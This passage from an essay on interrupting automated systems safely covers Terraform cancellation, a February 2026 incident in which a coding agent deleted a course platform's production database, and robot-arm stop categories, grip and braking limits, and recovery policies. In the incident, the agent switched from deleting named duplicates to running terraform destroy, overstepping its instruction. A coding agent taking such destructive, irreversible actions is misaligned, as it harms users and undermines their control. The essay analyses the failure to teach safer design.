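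A carefully designed stop can still fail if the stop command never reaches the running task. In some versions of the program that runs Terraform jobs on customers' own machines, a bug kept interrupts from reaching the running plan command, as HashiCorp's *Terraform Cloud Agent Unresponsive After Cancelling Run* acknowledges. Developers should test stop buttons on running tasks, including long ones.

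### The DataTalks.Club incident

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026, he stopped a coding agent partway through a Terraform apply, and the clean-up destroyed the system that held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev describes the sequence of events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

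On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He added the new site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate. He had also just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one.

With no state file, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls a plan to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He was letting the agent run commands without asking permission, so the apply started while he was still reading. He stopped it, but by then it had created some duplicate resources in AWS alongside the real system.

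At this point the course platform still worked, and only the duplicates had to be removed. Grigorev told the agent to delete just the new resources, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file from his previous computer. Thinking the deletions had finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.

The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice. When some deletions proved awkward, the agent proposed running terraform destroy instead, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That seemed logical to him, and he let it go ahead. What the command would delete had changed in the meantime:

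| Moment | What the state file listed | What destroy would have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the apply | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the cancelled apply | The new resources | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The course platform | The course platform |

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. AWS removed the automatic backups along with the database. Grigorev found out when the course website stopped loading.

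Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing state file alone did not endanger the course platform, because Terraform can destroy only what its state lists. The danger began when the old state file came back while the agent was still deleting resources. Grigorev blames himself for telling the agent about the archive before checking that the clean-up was finished, and for letting it run destructive commands.

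At about midnight, he upgraded to a support plan that added around 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff found a backup that was invisible in his account, and AWS restored the data 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He had not known about this backup, so the recovery is weak evidence that the backups he thought he had were adequate.

He now keeps backups outside Terraform, stores the state file remotely and has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Each night, a program tests the latest backup by building a new database from it and running a simple query. He reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

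### Lessons for agents

Knight and Grigorev could both have left their partial states alone for longer. Knight could have disconnected its router and investigated afterwards. If Grigorev's duplicates at AWS had cost 5 dollars an hour, leaving them until the next morning would have cost about 50 dollars. An agent that proposes a faster clean-up late at night should have to show that the clean-up is urgent.

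Both also used an undo operation that had been right for an earlier situation but no longer was, like cancelling a hotel room after a colleague has joined the booking. Terraform normally lists the resources it will destroy and waits for confirmation, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. He might have stopped if he had seen the course database on that list.

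Other lessons are harder to transfer, because an agent's steps are not fixed in advance. For a ten-step deployment script, 11 tests cover a stop before the first step and after each step. If an agent chooses between five actions at each of ten steps, there are almost 10 million possible sequences, too many to test. Expand and contract has the same limit, because someone has to work out which versions will run together at each stage before the first stage begins.

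Grigorev's agent switched methods partway through the clean-up, from deleting named resources to destroying everything listed in the state file. His instruction to spare production still applied, but the new method violated it. A tired engineer might also have switched methods during the task, but a deployment script would not have.

One remedy is to turn the agent's plan into a script before anything runs. Terraform can save a plan and later carry out exactly those actions, and HashiCorp's hosted version discards a saved plan if the state changes before someone applies it. If Grigorev had used that version and approved a saved plan to destroy the duplicates, swapping the state file would have cancelled the plan. Other agents could also draft a list of changes for the harness to apply, as they can to keep a database transaction short, but a person or a program would check the list first.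 If something unexpected happens, such as a resource that can't be deleted, the harness stops and the agent must draft a new list.

This takes time, gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful, and doesn't protect against a bad list that someone approves. To guard against that, Grigorev favours limiting what the agent can reach. He argues that blocking individual commands is weaker because a capable agent can find another command with the same effect. An agent that works on a test system should have no credentials for the live one. He hasn't gone that far himself. He moved the new website into a separate Terraform project but kept both projects in one AWS account, because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration.

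## Stopping a robot arm in mid-motion

A robot arm can do damage that nobody can undo, such as dropping a glass, whereas Amazon could restore Grigorev's database. An arm is also harder to stop than a program, because it keeps moving briefly after the stop command and gravity constantly pulls on the arm and its load. Cutting the power is usually harmless if the gripper is empty, but if the arm is holding, pouring, cutting or supporting something, a power cut can cause the accident that the operator wanted to prevent.

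### Three stop categories

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's own arms:

| Category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to a controlled stop | Off once the arm stands still |
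| 2 | The motors bring the arm to a controlled stop | On |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm can leave its programmed path. An arm reaching around a shelf could therefore hit it. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. Universal Robots still uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. This makes sense because a category 1 stop depends on controls that may no longer work.

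A category 1 stop also needs a time limit in case the controlled braking fails. In RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*, the power goes off after 300 milliseconds. An arm moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes exactly that long to stop. An arm that started at 2 m/s would still be moving at 0.5 m/s when the power went off, and the mechanical brakes would have to stop it.

A category 2 stop suits a short pause because the arm keeps its power, so it can hold its position and continue at once. But a fault could set the powered arm moving again, and *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for emergency stops. The latest robot safety standard also provides for a monitored standstill, in which safety-related controls check that a stopped arm stays still.

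### The normal stop in ISO 10218

That standard is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition replaced the one from 2011. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition adds a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift. This stop should not release the load unintentionally, and it is also meant to discourage workers from using the emergency stop for everyday stops. The EU listed the standard under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so authorities now presume that a robot built to the standard meets the safety requirements it covers.

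A person triggers the emergency stop, while a device such as a light barrier triggers the protective stop when somebody comes too close. By default, the standard requires a lower reliability grade for the emergency stop than for the protective stop. Designers can choose other grades if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

### What a power cut does to the task

Many industrial arms have joint brakes that springs close when the power fails. The brakes take a moment to grip. If one takes 50 milliseconds and nothing else resists, the load can fall by up to 1.2 centimetres, which can injure a worker whose fingers are underneath. KAN, a German workplace-safety body, describes draft requirements for power failures where gravity could move the arm in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*. Where safety depends on it, the robot needs a function that checks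 whether the arm is holding its position.

Even if the arm holds still, the task may not:

| Task | If all power goes at once | A better stop |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a box | A gripper that needs power lets go | Keep the grip and brake the arm gently |
| Pouring from a kettle | The arm holds the kettle tilted, and water keeps running out | Turn the kettle upright, then stop |
| Cutting with a rotating blade | The blade coasts on inside the material | Draw the blade out, then stop it |
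| Holding up a part while a worker fastens it | The arm may sag before its brakes grip | Hold the position under power, with monitoring |

Suppose the kettle holds one litre and pours 50 millilitres a second into an empty 250-millilitre cup. After the arm freezes, the cup overflows within five seconds and the kettle is empty after 20. A Category 2 stop doesn't help, because it also leaves the kettle tilted, so the arm needs a short wind-down.

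The equipment around the arm also has to stop in the right order. A welding torch should shut off immediately, but a suction pump holding a sheet of glass should lose power last. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until any parts that keep turning after a stop have come to rest.

All the stops in the right-hand column need electricity, so a designer also has to make what the middle column describes tolerable, for example by keeping people out from under the load.

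### Grippers that hold without power

The Machinery Directive requires that nothing a machine is holding should fall or be ejected when the power supply fails. An annex in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 on complete robot applications, matches the directive's requirements to the standard's own clauses. It assigns power failure to five clauses, including 5.9.1, the general clause on end-effectors (the grippers and tools at the end of an arm), and assigns falling and ejected objects to 5.9.1 alone. The gripper's designer therefore has to consider a power cut even if the arm has good brakes.

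*Gripper*, a page in a robot manual, gives the rule that a gripper should not drop its object when the electricity or compressed air stops. Springs can keep the fingers closed, and so can a screw drive that the load cannot turn backwards. A permanent magnet keeps holding in a power cut, unlike a plain electromagnet. A suction cup can have a valve that traps the vacuum, though the vacuum still leaks away. If the cup starts with twice the force it needs and loses a tenth of its original force every minute, it holds the load for five minutes, so this is a safe interruption point only if somebody arrives within that time.

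A gripper that never lets go is also dangerous, because it may have closed on a hand. IBF Solutions describes contact in which the robot clamps a body part and traps the person. Cutting the power may then leave the person clamped. Rescuers need to be able to move the robot without drive power, and ISO 10218 has clauses on this. The designer also has to give the gripper a manual release that a power cut doesn't trigger.

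### Braking distance and grip

An arm that brakes at 5 m/s² from 1.5 metres per second stops in

t = v / a = 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 seconds

and travels

d = v² / (2a) = 1.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.225 metres.

Braking twice as hard would halve both figures. If somebody's head were 15 centimetres away, the operator would want the harder stop, but the gripper might then drop the load.

Suppose the gripper holds a 1-kilogram box between two fingers, each pressing with 14 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is 0.4. Assume that both finger surfaces are vertical and run in the direction of travel, so that gravity and braking both act along them. Friction alone then has to hold the box up and slow it down. The two fingers together provide at most

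2 × 0.4 × 14 = 11.2 newtons.

Gravity takes 9.8 newtons of this. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 5 newtons, but horizontally, so the two combine by Pythagoras's theorem:

√(9.8² + 5²) = 11.0 newtons.

The gripper can just hold the box. The same calculation for other movements gives these results:

| Movement of the arm | Friction needed | Does the gripper hold the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 9.8 N | Yes |
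| Moving sideways, braking at 5 m/s² | 11.0 N | Yes |
| Moving sideways, braking at 10 m/s² | 14.0 N | No |
| Moving up, braking at 5 m/s² | 4.8 N | Yes |
| Moving down, braking at 5 m/s² | 14.8 N | No |

Whether an arm can stop without dropping a box depends on its direction of travel as well as its brakes. To stop a box it is lowering, the arm has to push it upwards, and the gripper must supply that force on top of supporting the box's weight. The gripper can hold the box on the way down only if the arm brakes at less than about 1.4 m/s². At that rate, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 80 centimetres to stop. An arm that must be able to stop within 22.5 centimetres without dropping the box therefore shouldn't lower it faster than about 0.8 metres per second.

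If the box in this example is damp and the coefficient of friction drops to 0.3, the fingers provide only 8.4 newtons and the box falls even when the arm stands still. ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2018), an older guide to grippers, lists grasping force, minimum friction and maximum acceleration among the limits a designer should consider. In a factory, an engineer can measure these for the one part the robot handles, but an AI agent that tidies a kitchen picks up things nobody has measured. It therefore needs a firmer grip, a lower speed or an estimate of how slippery each object is.

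A dropped load can travel further than the arm does while braking, so a safety zone that covers only the arm's reach and braking distance would be too small. If the gripper opens one metre above the floor while the arm is moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second, the box lands 68 centimetres further on, three times the arm's braking distance. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, warns that objects released by an end-effector can hit workers.

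### Blocks of future motions

A learned policy chooses a robot arm's motions from camera images as it goes, whereas a conventional robot program follows a path an engineer wrote in advance. Many learned policies output a block of future motions at a time, which makes the movement smoother and gives a slow model time to compute the next block. But if the software checks for a stop command only between blocks, the arm finishes the current block before stopping.

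At 1.5 metres per second, with braking at 5 m/s², the arm can travel this far after a stop command:

| When the software checks for a stop | Distance before braking, at most | Total distance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 milliseconds | 3 cm | 25.5 cm |
| Between blocks of a quarter of a second | 37.5 cm | 60 cm |
| Between blocks of one second | 150 cm | 172.5 cm |

A red emergency button avoids this delay if it acts on the motors directly. The delay affects stops that pass through the policy's software, such as a spoken "stop" or a command from the harness. These should go to the controller, the fast program that turns each planned motion into motor commands. The controller can interrupt a block at any point without waiting for the model.

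The controller can then slow the arm down along the rest of the block, which keeps it on the planned path. But at 1.5 metres per second, the arm needs 22.5 centimetres to stop, and less than that remains during the last 0.15 seconds of a block. If a stop command arrives in that period and the next block isn't ready, the controller has to brake the arm along an unplanned path, perhaps in a narrow gap between a shelf and a person. One remedy is to plan the stop in advance as well.

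### A stopping trajectory for every step

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, give the robot a verified stopping trajectory at every step. The arm always has a way to stop that a separate program has already checked. The method works in a cycle:

1. The learned policy proposes the next short motion.
2. The checking program works out how the arm would stop at the end of that motion.
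3. It calculates all the space that a person nearby could reach in the meantime, and compares it with the space that the arm would sweep through.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the motion, and the new stopping trajectory replaces the old one. If they might overlap, the arm follows the old stopping trajectory.

The policy can propose any motion without breaking the safety guarantee, because the old trajectory passed its check before the arm started the current motion. The guarantee holds as long as the robot starts in a safe state, the sensors detect the person, the person moves no faster than the assumed maximum speed, and the brakes work as modelled. Thumm and Althoff tested the method in simulation with recordings of human movements. The method also helped the policy learn, because collisions no longer ended training runs early.

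Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1.5. If the program checks the motion in blocks of a tenth of a second, the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop and travels at most 37.5 centimetres. The person covers 64 centimetres in that time, so the arm has to begin stopping when the two are about one metre apart. If the arm could stop only after a one-second block, that distance would be 3.8 metres, and the arm would hardly ever move in a normal workshop.

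Braking at 10 m/s² would reduce the one metre to 66 centimetres, but the box from the earlier example would fall. The guarantee covers only collisions between arms and people. A designer who also wants to protect the load, or a person's feet, has to add the grip limit to the check, so that the program accepts only stopping trajectories during which the gripper can keep hold of the load. The robot then works more slowly near people when it is carrying something slippery.

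During training, these stops are interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. A learner that takes them into account may learn to avoid moves that bring the arm close to people. That is desirable here, as long as the learner cannot switch off the checking program.

### Backup policies

A stopping trajectory brings the arm to rest, which isn't enough if the arm is tilting a tray of glasses. A backup policy, also called a recovery policy, can act after something has started to go wrong, for example by levelling the tray before stopping the arm. Engineers can write a recovery by hand for one known tray, but a household robot meets too many situations for that, so researchers have tried training recovery policies instead.

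Recovery RL, a method that Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, gives the robot one policy for the task and another for moving away from danger. A third component estimates how likely the task policy's next action is to lead to a violation, such as a collision. If the estimate is too high, the recovery policy takes over until the danger has passed. The estimator and the recovery policy first learn from examples of violations, so the robot doesn't have to discover every danger by itself. In simulations and on a physical robot, the method balanced completing the task and avoiding violations better than the earlier methods it was compared with.

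Unlike a verified stopping trajectory, a learned recovery has no guarantee. Both the estimate and the recovery policy can be wrong, most likely in situations that the training examples didn't cover. But the two remedies work well together. The backup policy can try to level the tray while the checking program makes sure that the arm can still stop before it reaches anyone, so a failed recovery breaks the glasses but doesn't injure people.

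A person's stop command could also start the backup policy, so that the robot levels the tray before it halts. That is reasonable when the user has changed their mind. But if the arm is behaving strangely, the user has little reason to trust a second learned policy that uses the same cameras.

### Failure detectors

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs motions for the robot. These models often fail at tasks that differ from their training, and the robot may keep moving after the task has gone wrong. A failure detector runs alongside the model and raises an alarm.

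SAFE, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, computes a failure score from the model's internal signals. The researchers train it on successful and failed runs and test it on tasks it hasn't seen. SAFE only raises the alarm. Gu and colleagues mention that the robot could then stop, go back or ask for help, but choosing among these is a separate problem, and the right choice depends on what the arm is doing.

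Asking for help makes sense for a robot that has picked up the wrong cup, since it can stand still and wait. The robot with the tilted kettle has five seconds before the cup overflows, too little time for most people to read a message and answer it, so it should turn the kettle upright before asking.

Some failures happen too fast for any alarm to help. A box that slips from the gripper one metre above the floor lands after 0.45 seconds, so a detector that takes half a second to register the slip responds only after the box has landed. The grip calculation therefore has to prevent the slip.

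False alarms also interrupt an arm that is working normally. Suppose a detector checks the robot ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. If the checks are independent, a one-minute task has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. This is a nuisance if the arm only pauses under power, but a hazard if the alarm cuts the power while the arm is carrying a full pan. A developer should therefore match the response to the detector's confidence, for example by slowing the arm at a moderate score and stopping it only at a high one.

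### Starting again after a stop

Robot arms have restarted and injured people who thought a stopped arm was safe. OSHA describes a worker who cleaned a light sensor's reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it caused the sensor to signal that the robot could resume, and the arm hit the worker. In another accident, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped its power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. Removing the cause of a stop, or restoring power, should not by itself restart the motion. A person should have to give a separate command after checking that the area is clear.

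A robot running a learned policy also needs a new image of the scene before it moves again. If the controller saved the unfinished part of a block of motions, the policy chose those motions using an image from before the stop. Since then, somebody may have moved the cup or stepped into the arm's path. The controller should discard the old block and get a new one from the policy.

The policy may still choose a bad action, because a stop can produce a situation that was not in its training data. People who record demonstrations for robots usually perform the task smoothly from start to finish, so the recordings may not include an arm standing still halfway to the shelf or a box lying on the floor. If the policy takes recent motion into account, it may treat an arm at rest as a sign that the task is finished, since the arm rested only at the beginning and end of the demonstrations.

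After a category 1 stop, the arm is still on the path the policy chose, so at least its position is familiar. After a category 0 stop, it may be off the path, with a load that has shifted in the gripper. A simple remedy is to move the arm slowly back to a known starting position and begin the task again, if the way back is clear and the gripper's sensors confirm what it is holding. This doesn't work for half-poured water or a half-finished cut. For those tasks, developers could record demonstrations in which someone stops the arm at a random moment, changes something and then finishes the job.

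### Robots that fall when the power goes

An arm bolted to the floor stays upright without electricity, but a two-legged robot has to move its joints constantly to keep its balance. Cutting its power makes it fall, so a category 0 stop can itself be dangerous. A 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor can release about 530 joules when it falls, more than 50 times as much as the 1-kilogram box falling from one metre. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall and topples without bending, it can hit anyone within 1.7 metres, even if it was standing still when somebody pressed the button.

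A category 1 stop suits such a robot better, because the robot can kneel or sit down before its power goes off. Its battery, motors and balance software must keep working during the stop, so the robot has to be fail-operational. If the balance software has failed, the robot may be unable to kneel, and only distance protects the people around it. Distance also matters in a controlled stop, because if kneeling takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can come 3.2 metres closer before the robot is down.

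ISO 10218 doesn't settle these questions. Its part on robot applications excludes mobility hazards when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform, and it doesn't apply to service robots that the public can approach. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It was still a draft in 2025, so companies that put walking robots into warehouses that year had to decide for themselves what counted as a safe stop. One cautious arrangement is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall until it has knelt and its power is off.
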